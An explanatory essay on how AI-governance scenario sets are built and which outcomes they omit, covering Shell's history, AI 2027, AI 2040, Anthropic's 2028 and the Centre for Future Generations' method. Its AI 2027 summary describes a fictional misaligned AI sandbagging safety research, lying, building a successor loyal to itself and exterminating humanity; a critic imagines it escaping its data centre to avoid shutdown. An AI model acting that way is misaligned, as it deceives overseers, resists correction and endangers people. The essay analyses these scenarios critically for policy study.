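# Scenarios of AI futures: how they are built and which outcomes they leave out

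## What a scenario set is and why AI governance uses them

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future might unfold from the present under stated assumptions. People who work on the governance of advanced AI often use scenarios because they must choose policies now for systems that nobody has built yet. They usually publish several futures together. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells one story with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", in which an American company automates its own AI research. A few months later, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Advanced AI*, which sets out five scenarios for policymakers, with two endings each. Kokotajlo's team wrote for a wider public, but policymakers read *AI 2027* too, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction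 to a podcast episode about the team's later work.

An official who read only *AI 2027* would have two futures to prepare for, and superintelligent AI arrives in both. The Centre for Future Generations' set is broader. Its web edition, *The future of AI*, has ten endings, and in one of them AI progress stalls, AI stocks crash and AI becomes one more ordinary tool.

A *scenario set* is the group of scenarios a team presents together as the futures worth considering. An *ending* is the final state a scenario reaches, such as extinction, one state's dominance or a stable agreement. A *branch point* is the event or decision where a scenario splits into two or more. Kokotajlo's team finished one ending first, then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. The set deserves as much scrutiny as any scenario in it, because readers can easily mistake it for a list of everything that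 might happen.

### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

A forecast states what its maker expects to happen, while a scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, whether or not its writer believes they will. Pierre Wack, the French economist who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, argued for scenarios by pointing to how forecasts fail. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) conceded that forecasts are often reasonably accurate but thought this made them dangerous. Forecasters generally assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail at the large shifts, when people most need them. He gave the example of five prominent American forecasters whose median forecast in the summer of 1981 was 2.1 percent growth for 1982, a year in which the economy shrank by 1.8 percent.

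Widening the range does not fix this. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) treats possible oil prices of $20 and $40 a barrel as alternative forecasts rather than scenarios, because by its definition a scenario must describe how the world got there.

A plan states what somebody should do. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) divides a full foresight project into six steps: framing, scanning, forecasting, visioning, planning and acting. The forecasting step produces scenarios, and somebody then has to choose a preferred future before the planning step produces strategies. Writers on AI often combine these steps. Kokotajlo's team gave "predictive accuracy" as the goal of *AI 2027*, which makes it a forecast in the form of a story. In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United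 States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The team explicitly recommends such a deal there, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026).

The standard scheme in futures research sorts these uses into three types. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a given target. By that scheme, *AI 2027* is predictive, the Centre for Future Generations set is exploratory and *AI 2040* is normative. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) used the scheme as background for a systematic review, *Scenarios in Computing Research*. They searched ten years of papers in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for work that used scenarios to think about emerging technologies, and kept 59 of 555 records. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, all but one of them published in 2022 or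 later. Most of the 59 had modest aims. The largest group, 22 papers, used stories to learn what users and other affected people wanted from a technology, and only ten aimed mainly to anticipate threats, so the review is indirect evidence about the large geopolitical scenario sets used in AI governance.

Its general warning that scenarios are not neutral still applies to them. Barnett and colleagues quoted an earlier scholar's judgment that scenarios are "always selective and political". They did not test that claim, but their counts show one way it can hold. In 21 of the papers, participants only ranked, rated or commented on scenarios, and in 19 of those 21, experts alone had written the scenarios. Those participants could judge the futures they were given but had no way to add one, and an official who receives a finished set of AI futures is in no better position.

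Governments accept that selectivity because they have little else to guide them. The Centre for Future Generations argued that historical analogies are of limited use for AI because capabilities grow fast, AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and geopolitics are unsettled. Officials also want to know beforehand whether a policy that works in one future may fail in another. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), gives British policymakers five futures for that purpose. GO-Science built them by combining six critical uncertainties and left out policy interventions so that officials could test their own policies against each future. A set built that way is of little help in understanding how a treaty might come about, which is acceptable if the only aim is to test domestic policy.

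Kokotajlo's team also considered the effort worthwhile because describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and because concrete predictions let others judge years later who was right. The hosts of a podcast from Lawfare, a site on law and national security, discussed a related practice called "scenario scrutiny", in which people test a policy proposal by writing out in detail how it would work.

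### From RAND to Shell

Most accounts, including SRI's *Scenario planning*, begin with Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the military during the Cold War. Kahn urged people to "think the unthinkable", starting with the consequences of nuclear war. Bishop and colleagues class his technique as "genius forecasting" because it relied on his own judgment and RAND's research capacity, with little formal procedure. Cornelius and colleagues instead trace the method to Kahn's later work with Anthony Wiener at the Hudson Institute. Kahn and Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and points of decision, so the sequence matters as much as the ending. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) still uses this definition.

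Shell turned to scenarios because its worldwide planning system, introduced in 1965, looked only six years ahead. It soon found this too short for an oil company, whose projects take so long to build. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), a small "futures" operation then developed under two planners, Ted Newland and a colleague named Davidson. Newland began with a study of the year 2000, and by mid-1971 senior executives had the first oil-price scenarios.

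Wack had been trying out Kahn's approach at Shell's French company. In 1970 he and his colleagues picked two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. They gave each uncertainty two values and combined them into a two-by-two grid of four scenarios.

This two-axis grid became the standard technique. The planner chooses two important uncertainties, names the extremes of each, writes a story for each of the four combinations and works out what each would mean for the decision. Peter Schwartz, Wack's successor at Shell, popularised it in his 1991 best-seller, *The Art of the Long View*. In 2007 Bishop and colleagues complained that most practitioners did not know they had a choice of techniques, and listed eight categories with 23 variations. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) used another writer's phrase, "methodological chaos",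 to describe the field in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*.

Bishop and colleagues credit Wack with creating the grid, although he was disappointed with his first one. He wrote that crossing obvious uncertainties gave him only simplistic strategies that conflicted with one another. It helped to study the uncertainties until some of them turned out not to be uncertain. Shell's planners went through the oil exporters one by one and found that none had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the income. No exporter therefore had good reason to pump as much as the oil companies were counting on, and a break in supply began to look almost inevitable. The scenarios that Wack's group presented in September 1972 put the break in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

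Planners describe this as the method's great success. It was one in foresight, but it was less effective at changing what people did. Wack himself estimated that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them.

### Why sets stay small

The 1972 package had six scenarios, which Wack later called "far too many". *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of him in a management journal, gives his rule as never more than four scenarios, and ideally three. Two of the three should be different worlds, and the other should be a "surprise-free" future that continues present thinking, included to show how fragile that thinking is. He also warned that managers tend to split the difference between an optimistic story and a pessimistic one, and to pick the middle of three stories along a single line as the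 most likely. A set that offers policymakers a race and a slowdown runs the risk that they will split the difference.

Scenario sets are also kept small to limit the work of producing them. Wack's French team found that describing each of four scenarios in the detail of a normal company plan would almost quadruple their work. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, scenario workshops usually produce three to five stories because a few experts in a room have time to consider only so many factors. The Centre for Future Generations capped its set at ten to avoid overwhelming readers.

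The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of uncertainties, so a small set of scenarios can leave most of them out. Two uncertainties with two values each make four combinations. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five uncertainties with three values each, which make 3⁵, or 243, combinations. A set of five stories would cover about 2 percent of those. Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled possible wars among six countries, which form 15 pairs. Each pair can be at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns.

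Such figures exaggerate the loss, since many combinations are impossible, remote or barely different from their neighbours. When Abdelwahed and colleagues had a program search for every pattern of war that the six countries could reach from January 2021 within five events, it returned eight. Each of the three wars that broke out among those countries by the start of 2026 was the ending of one of the eight. That is more scenarios than a workshop normally writes, but few enough for people to read. The result deserves some caution because the test ran in hindsight, a similar model of the Suez Canal missed the production stops of January 2024, and no search can find a future made of events that its designers did not include.

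According to the profile, Wack judged a finished scenario set by what it left out and whether it led to action. It is hard to do well on both, because adding scenarios lowers the chance of missing something important but also makes a busy minister less likely to act on the result.

### The terms of AI scenarios

*Superintelligence*, or ASI, is AI that substantially outperforms humans at all strategically relevant cognitive tasks. Most AI scenarios reach it through *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do most of the work of developing better AI systems. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers describe it by its speed and the number of actors involved. In a *plateau*, AI progress slows before AI systems can take over AI research.

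An actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its lead is large enough for it to overpower all its rivals combined. A world is *multipolar* when several actors have significant power and none can dominate the rest.

Teams that build scenario sets have to turn such terms into tests, and the tests affect what the sets include. The Centre for Future Generations counted AI research as automated once AI agents could speed up the whole process at least threefold, whether or not anyone used them that way. It called a takeoff discontinuous if a leading developer went from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month. It tied decisive strategic advantage to AI systems that can undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by improving missile defence or hacking military sites. Under this narrower test, a state that used AI to take over most of the world economy would not have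 a decisive advantage as long as its rivals' missiles still worked, even if those rivals had become heavily dependent on it.

### Which futures drop out

Small scenario sets are especially likely to leave out *intermediate outcomes*, which lie between catastrophe and full success, or between no treaty and a comprehensive one. For example, the United States and China might inspect each other's largest data centres, but no one else's, and keep that partial arrangement for twenty years.

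*Path-dependent outcomes* depend on the order of events as well as on which events occur. For example, inspections might work if they begin before AI systems take over AI research, but if they begin a year later, they might come too late to stop whoever was already ahead. The two-axis grid is especially likely to hide these outcomes because its four cells describe end states, and, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, many different sequences of events can lead to the same one.

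*Multi-actor outcomes* depend on the choices of more than the one or two parties at the centre of the story. The Centre for Future Generations at first assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. It added the outcome in which nations act with more restraint and a multipolar standoff lasts only after it received outside feedback.

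## Deciding whether a scenario predicts, explores or recommends

A team has to decide what its scenarios are for before it chooses variables, because the purpose determines which outcomes it can fairly leave out. A forecaster can omit very unlikely outcomes, but a team exploring what could happen has less freedom to do so, because an unlikely future may still wreck a policy. An advocate can ignore every future except the desired one, as long as readers know they are reading advocacy. Problems arise when one document combines two of these purposes. The best-known AI scenarios all do this to some degree, even *AI 2027*, which claims to be only a prediction.

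### The story of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. They worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style, and they published it in April 2025.

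The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and gathers its best researchers around a single company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

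Agent-3 automates coding in March 2027, and by September its successor, Agent-4, is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is also *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. Training rewarded it mostly for succeeding at tasks and only a little for honesty. The first evidence of misalignment is circumstantial. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise disturbs them, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage it. In October somebody leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and the White House responds to the uproar by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The scenario branches on the committee's vote on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

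In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the company, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. Two years later, after an arms build-up, the American and Chinese systems arrange a peace under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor inherits their goals, and in mid-2030 it wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones.

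In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches the model lying and shuts it down. The replacement is weaker but reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is planning. OpenBrain loses its lead by changing course, but recovers because the President has used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to transfer most of its American rivals' computing power to it. By April 2028 it has a superintelligence that appears to be aligned. That system makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, which betrays its own government. Around 2030 a bloodless coup leads to elections in China, and countries begin to join a world government under United Nations branding and American control.

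Whether humanity goes extinct or settles the solar system depends on whether two committee members change their votes. The endings are otherwise surprisingly similar. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, and in both endings AI systems, not diplomats, work out the terms of the peace. In the happier ending, the Oversight Committee still controls the AI systems. The team thought the committee might either give up that power or keep it indefinitely, and discussed both possibilities in a side note but wrote neither as an ending. Permanent rule by a small committee therefore remains possible in the ending that most readers will remember as the good one.

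### Two endings chosen by different rules

The team wrote the race ending because it seemed the most plausible continuation. For the slowdown ending, it asked how events would most likely go from the same bad position if humans were to remain in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged in a footnote that this was harder, because they were trying to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. The race ending is therefore a forecast and the slowdown ending a conditional forecast, so readers have no reason to treat them as equally likely.

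The authors did not want readers to treat the slowdown branch as advice either. They thought the committee was right to slow down, but they did not endorse many of the later choices in either branch and said their own recommendations would be quite different. They also denied mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The *AI 2027* team had tried to write an ending closer to what they wanted. In it, both countries' leading projects stop after finding clear evidence of misalignment, and humans negotiate a treaty to pause development. Researchers then take one to twenty years, or longer, to solve the problem. A member of the team later explained that it had been hard to make this feel realistic. That is a legitimate reason to leave an ending out of a forecast. But many people read *AI 2027* to find out what choices were available, and they did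 not find a long, human-made pause among them because the team could not write a convincing path to it.

Critics attacked the two endings from opposite sides. Max Harms, in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as one author's opinion, thought only the race was realistic and called the slowdown "an exercise in hope". Harms expected Agent-4 to have read *AI 2027* on the internet, to know that the committee might shut it down, and to have escaped from its data centre as a precaution. Harms also doubted that American or Chinese leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in the slowdown, arguing that if one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and if both paused, the people who wanted to go faster would take their models elsewhere.

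The team had considered that Agent-4 might protect itself. They replied that it might be brilliant at AI research but much weaker at office politics, or that the committee might cut Agent-4's memory before it learned of the decision. In a third reply, they came close to conceding the point. The race ending already depicts an Agent-4 that can get its way through persuasion, so the objection counts against the plausibility of the slowdown. Harms therefore has the stronger argument about realism, though the team had never claimed that the slowdown was the more likely ending.

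The day after publication, a blogger named Sergey argued in *LessDoom* that most readers would ignore the disclaimers and see a policy endorsement, because one ending leads to abundance and democracy and the other to everybody's death. Sergey also objected that no ending was devoted to the main risk of an American slowdown, a greater chance that Chinese labs win.

The second complaint needs some qualification. The slowdown does cost OpenBrain its lead, and DeepCent draws level for a while. But the President's transfer of computing power rescues the American side, and the team never wrote the version in which this fails. It invited critics to write the missing branches and offered prizes for the best. A later scenario from the same project, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), changes two assumptions. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and events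 no longer depend on shutting down Agent-4 successfully. Neither change produces the Chinese victory that Sergey asked for.

Even the race ending is an unusual kind of forecast. The authors chose 2027 because it was their *mode*, the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, were later. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team had in mind.

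Harms explained why a story made of plausible steps shows AI developing too fast. Wars, tariffs on chips and the arrest of an important chief executive are each too unlikely to include, but some such event will probably happen, and such events can delay AI more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up. A longer story is also less likely to come true in full. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A team that is trying to predict and always picks the most likely next step will therefore leave out nearly all surprises, including those that would give governments more time.

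### AI 2040 as a recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the authors as Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo from the earlier team, with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The project's announcement described Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", but said it was plausible enough to aim for. Alexander, who also worked on it, called it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

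The story starts from the present and reaches a presidential election in 2028 in which AI is the main issue. The new administration can then follow one of five plans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*:

- Plan A, a coordinated slowdown: the United States makes a deal with China.
- Plan B, fight China: the United States sabotages rival projects to buy time.
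- Plan C, burn the lead: the leading side spends its advantage on safety, roughly as in *AI 2027* but with more awareness of the danger.
- Plan D, race: developers head for superintelligence as fast as they can.
- Plan S, shut it all down.

Under Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, after governments have agreed to share research and audit data centres. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". The authors have some sympathy for Plan S but do not recommend it, because they think a shutdown would be unstable and hard to get people to accept.

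The list is a better guide to the available choices than the pair of endings in *AI 2027*, because it separates a treaty from a unilateral slowdown and includes a full halt as its own option. It also shows how a scenario's purpose affects what it includes. A negotiated slowdown had seemed too unrealistic for the 2025 forecast, yet fifteen months later a similar idea was the centrepiece of a much longer work. That work was recommending a deal, so the deal had to be good and have some chance of happening, but it didn't have to have become likely.

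The strongest criticism of this approach came from Richard Ngo, who had worked part-time for the AI Futures Project for a year, criticising drafts. The project paid him to write up his remaining objections and publish them at the launch, and it did not review the text first. The payment could have biased him, but it does not seem to have softened his critique, in which he challenges the premise of the whole work.

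Ngo argued that *AI 2040* is an "optimistic forecast" rather than a forecast or a set of recommendations. This form can show in detail how the parts of a good future might fit together, but readers cannot tell which parts the authors want, which they are indifferent to, and which they dislike but included for realism.

Ngo's main example is in the title. In 2038 alignment becomes a science, in 2039 people begin to trust AI systems, and in 2040 humanity hands over control of the world to them. Ngo asked whether this was the best future the authors could imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or a good one that it would be easy to persuade people to support. He wanted a far slower handover, because ordinary people could hardly understand and consent to such a change in two years. If the authors agreed with him and merely thought anything slower was infeasible, readers couldn't tell from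 the story, because an optimistic forecast leaves out both undesirable and implausible outcomes.

Ngo made the same point about speed. In the scenario, the world after the slowdown goes through "five centuries in five years", and he doubted that anyone wants that, even people who favour rapid progress. He argued that deciding how far to depart from the expected future is a political choice, and that when a group known for caution settles on a fast timetable, slower ones look less achievable. He advised removing every date after the deal.

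Mowshowitz agreed that "optimistic forecast" was an accurate description but did not think the problem had a solution. He argued that anyone who tells a story has to follow one path and balance hope against realism, or else tell no stories at all. He defended the dates because critics would have laughed at a scenario without them. He also reported that the authors, too, would prefer a slower handover.

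That last remark supports Ngo more than it answers him. If the authors wanted a slower handover but wrote a fast one to be realistic, then a central event in their scenario is not what they recommend, and readers had to learn this from someone else. Larsen replied more directly by pointing to a supplement that separates the scenario's aspirational parts from its realistic ones. This should satisfy a careful reader, but it will not reach most people, since Mowshowitz himself expected most of those who discuss Plan A never to read the plan. Larsen was soon correcting an economics blogger who thought the plan was to pause while people work out what to do. Plan A actually recommends advancing quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and pausing only then.

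### Anthropic's two worlds

Some scenario pairs openly argue for particular policies. In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published *2028*, an essay on competition with China that describes two ways the world could look in 2028. The scenarios come after a long argument that democracies must lead in AI, and before a list of policies meant "to ensure we land in scenario one".

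In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips and stopped evasion through smuggling and foreign data centres. It has also disrupted *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Democracies have adopted AI quickly. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for what American labs release in 2028. Democracies write the rules, and Anthropic thinks cooperation with China on safety is most likely in this scenario.

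In the second world, the United States has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls, and distillation continues. Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and it sells cheap data centres and models abroad, especially to poorer countries. Anthropic's introduction describes Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but the full scenario goes no further than near parity, so it leaves out a world in which China is clearly ahead.

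These worlds differ in three policies: chip controls, action against distillation, and support for adoption. If each can succeed or fail, there are eight combinations, and Anthropic describes only the two in which all three succeed or all three fail. The policies are not fully independent. Anthropic notes that distillation takes a lot of computing power, so tighter chip controls would also hinder it. That justifies leaving out one or two of the other six combinations, but hardly all of them.

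One missing combination is a large American lead in models with faster Chinese adoption. Anthropic says elsewhere in the essay that quick adoption could outweigh weaker models, which makes this combination a serious possibility by its own reasoning. Another is near parity with a safety agreement. Anthropic expects talks to go best when America is far ahead, but a critic of Plan A whom Mowshowitz cites thinks China might accept equality and would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. If that critic is right, the two countries would reach an agreement only in the combination Anthropic left out.

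Leaving out these outcomes helps Anthropic's argument, because a world in which tighter controls succeed and China still gains the advantage would weaken the case for relying on controls. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese firms whose access it wants to restrict. This doesn't make the policies wrong, and the essay openly argues for them. But its two scenarios are unsuitable for testing export controls, because Anthropic wrote them to support those controls.

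### Asking why an outcome is missing

When an outcome is missing from a scenario set, it helps to ask whether the makers left it out because they thought it unlikely, did not want it, or considered it outside their subject.

When a scenario leaves out an outcome as unlikely, it should give a probability. *AI 2027* dropped a pause negotiated by humans because it seemed unrealistic, and a reader would want to know whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. When a team leaves out an outcome because it does not want it, people who have to prepare for failure need to add it back. *AI 2040* does some of this itself by considering what would happen if China cheated aggressively or if regulators approved flawed safety cases.

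Readers need other sources for outcomes that fall outside a scenario set's subject. Anthropic names political stability during the economic transition as one of four fronts in the competition but then sets it aside, so neither of its scenarios shows the United States leading in AI while its politics fall apart. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out that all five plans in *AI 2040* assume superintelligence will arrive by 2040 unless governments make an enormous effort to prevent it. Mowshowitz accepts that premise and says that people who reject it should oppose Plan A. A minister who is unsure about the premise needs a set that includes a scenario in which AI progress levels off.

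Authors do not always separate these reasons. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI becomes so important in *AI 2027* that "everything else just sort of gets steamrolled by it". That sounds like a choice of subject, and it is also a prediction that wars, elections and recessions will not matter much. Persuasion can be a reason too. Ngo thought *AI 2040* relied too heavily on the idea of a race with China, and Mowshowitz answered that without it most people would have dismissed the scenario as unrealistic.

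Sometimes the reason for leaving out an outcome is unclear. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that Plan A's alternatives did not include a plain government takeover of the AI companies. The reader thought that the Defense Production Act would provide the legal authority and the companies' unpopularity the motive. *AI 2027* uses that law in its slowdown ending, so the authors knew about it. They may have considered a takeover improbable, or a bad idea, or a subject for another project. An official would want to know which, because only improbability is a reason to prepare less for a takeover.

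## Choosing the variables and discarding combinations

*AI 2040* doesn't explain why it has no scenario in which the government simply takes over the AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations published the variables it started with, the ones it kept and its four rules for discarding combinations, so readers can redo the arithmetic and more easily work out why its own set leaves out a given scenario.

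The method is *morphological analysis*. A team lists the variables that matter, gives each one a few possible values, forms every combination and then discards some. The Centre chose it because it can handle more variables than a two-axis grid. It also makes a team consider combinations that nobody would have thought to write a story about. But it can't produce a future that depends on a variable missing from the list, and people still have to decide which combinations to discard.

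### From 25 variables to nine

The team began with 25 variables that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or whether to rewrite an international agreement. It kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question concerns *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Variable | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs |
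| Automated AI research | AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method gives AI systems their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
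| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | The public can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on developing the most powerful models |

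If all 25 variables were yes-or-no, they would make 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.6 million. Nine such variables make 2⁹, or 512, so the largest cut came from reducing the number of variables, before anyone examined individual combinations.

To make that cut, the team looked for variables that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped *upstream* variables, which matter mainly because they influence one of the nine, and *downstream* variables, which mainly follow from them. It dropped public backlash, for example, because backlash would act mostly by slowing development or making a treaty more likely. The published tables list ten upstream variables and three downstream ones, which leaves three of the original 25 unaccounted for.

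Removing upstream variables avoids double counting, but an event can have effects that the remaining variables don't capture. The team classed a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan as upstream because it could cause an economic crisis, slow the growth of computing power and make an arms race more likely. An invasion of Taiwan is still a central event in Hot War, one of the set's ten endings.

The treatment of jobs is more questionable. The Centre classed job loss as downstream because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. When GO-Science updated its British scenarios, it instead made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, after peer reviewers' comments, to distinguish how widely people use AI from what AI does to their jobs. AI reaches the same level of capability in two of its five scenarios. In one, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved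 in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In the other, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. A finance ministry would care about that difference more than almost any other between the two, but scenarios that derive job loss from capability alone would miss it.

### What four rules remove

Judging each of the 512 futures separately would take a long time, so the Centre for Future Generations looked at pairs and triplets of values. Forbidding one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, and forbidding one triplet removes an eighth. The team published four such rules. The right-hand column below shows the running total after each rule.

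| Discarded combination | The team's reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 512 |
| Escalating rivalry without automated AI research | AI would probably not become a national-security priority without very rapid gains | 384 |
| Neither scalable alignment nor automated AI research | Misalignment is less dangerous when AI is less capable | 320 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no multilateral agreement | The two cannot both hold unless countries coordinate development | 280 |
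| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy, and the set had to stay manageable | 210 |

Automated research, alignment and rivalry make eight combinations, and the rules leave five of them. These are all four with automated research and one without it. The rules also leave seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, lead and agreement, and three of the four for open models and guardrails. No rule restricts useful agents, so both values remain. That leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations, or about 41 percent of the original 512.

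The rules also show that the nine variables are less independent than the team wanted. There would be no reason to forbid the pair if rivalry and automated research were unrelated.

### Rivalry without automation, openness without disaster

The rule on rivalry assumes that governments respond to what AI can already do, but they may also respond to what they expect it to do. In *AI 2027*, China gathers its researchers around one company when AI has sped up the leading American lab's algorithmic progress by only about 50 percent, well short of the Centre's threefold threshold.

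GO-Science kept a world of this kind. In its Open Frontier story, AI accelerates AI research but does not fully automate it. Even so, the world has split into American and Chinese spheres, states launch cyberattacks on each other's infrastructure, and conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips. The comparison isn't exact, because AI could speed up research threefold without fully automating it. The Centre also counts rivalry as "yes" only if both governments start big projects aimed at a decisive advantage, and lesser hostility counts as "no". In the Centre's Big AI scenario, as Özcan and colleagues describe it, AI agents speed up research by half and Beijing spends heavily on chips and AI, but neither side starts an arms race. The rule therefore allows some rivalry without automation but removes the more intense kind, which a defence ministry most needs to plan for.

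By contrast, the team said outright that it left out futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse even though it thought they might well happen. It considered futures with misuse more useful to policymakers. It set a high threshold for large-scale misuse: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3 percent in election outcomes.

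That is a reasonable choice for officials preparing for attacks but a poor one for officials deciding whether to ban open models, who also need to know what would be lost by banning them if they turned out to be fairly safe. The Centre's main web page lists preventing the concentration of power among the benefits of open models, provided that defences are strong, but its rule excludes the combination of powerful open models and strong defences.

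A milder version appears in A Bright Winter, where companies release older or smaller models, people adapt them to local languages and needs, and nobody uses AI to make a new bioweapon. But AI progress has stalled in that ending. The set therefore includes scenarios with harmless open models and scenarios with very powerful ones, but none where open models are both.

### Where the wording and the codes disagree

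The Centre for Future Generations described each rule for discarding combinations in words and then in code, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, but the two versions of the rule on open models don't match. The description says the team discarded combinations with open models but no misuse. The code discards combinations of powerful open models and failed guardrails, which is roughly the case the team meant to keep. Applied literally, the code would seem to remove Decentralised Mayhem, an ending in which researchers strip the safeguards from a powerful open model and hackers use it against retailers, logistics networks and town governments. That ending is in the published set, so the description is probably right. Even so, the guardrails variable fits the rule badly, because its definition covers closed models and biological design tools but doesn't mention open models.

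The rule about the American lead has a worse problem, because a "narrow" lead means less than a year in the list of variables but at least a year in the explanation of the rule.

Under the list's definition, an American front-runner with a narrow lead is impossible, because no company can be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. The rule can therefore only remove futures with a front-runner from another country. That includes a future where a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, since an American developer that has fallen behind is also, strictly speaking, less than a year ahead. Under the explanation's definition, the rule removes a future where an American company is a year ahead of both its domestic rivals and China. Both futures make sense, and the team's stated reason, that private companies currently lead AI development, doesn't rule out either.

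A smaller oddity is that the alignment rule, read literally, keeps futures without automated AI research only if someone has already worked out how to align systems too advanced for humans to judge. The team probably meant to stop distinguishing between solved and unsolved alignment in those futures.

Each version of a rule removes the same number of combinations, so the count stays at 210. But the versions remove different futures, and an official would want to know whether the team had dismissed Chinese dominance or the dominance of a single American company.

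### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The four rules left 210 combinations, and reducing these to about ten was harder. The team stopped looking at pairs and asked which broad stories were "must-have". Within each story, it considered whether changing one variable would alter the lessons for policy or only vary the details. Each of the final ten or so stands for about 21 combinations on average.

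The methodology gives one example, a story in which AI research is automated, the American lead is narrow and no treaty exists. Of the 210 combinations, 24 fit that description, and researchers have solved alignment in half of them. That difference surely matters, because it affects whether the competing superpowers can control their own AI systems. The team said it had checked whether alignment and open models made a meaningful difference, but it did not publish the result, and the example ends in an ellipsis where the codes should be. The team did acknowledge that grouping had eliminated "some nuanced variations".

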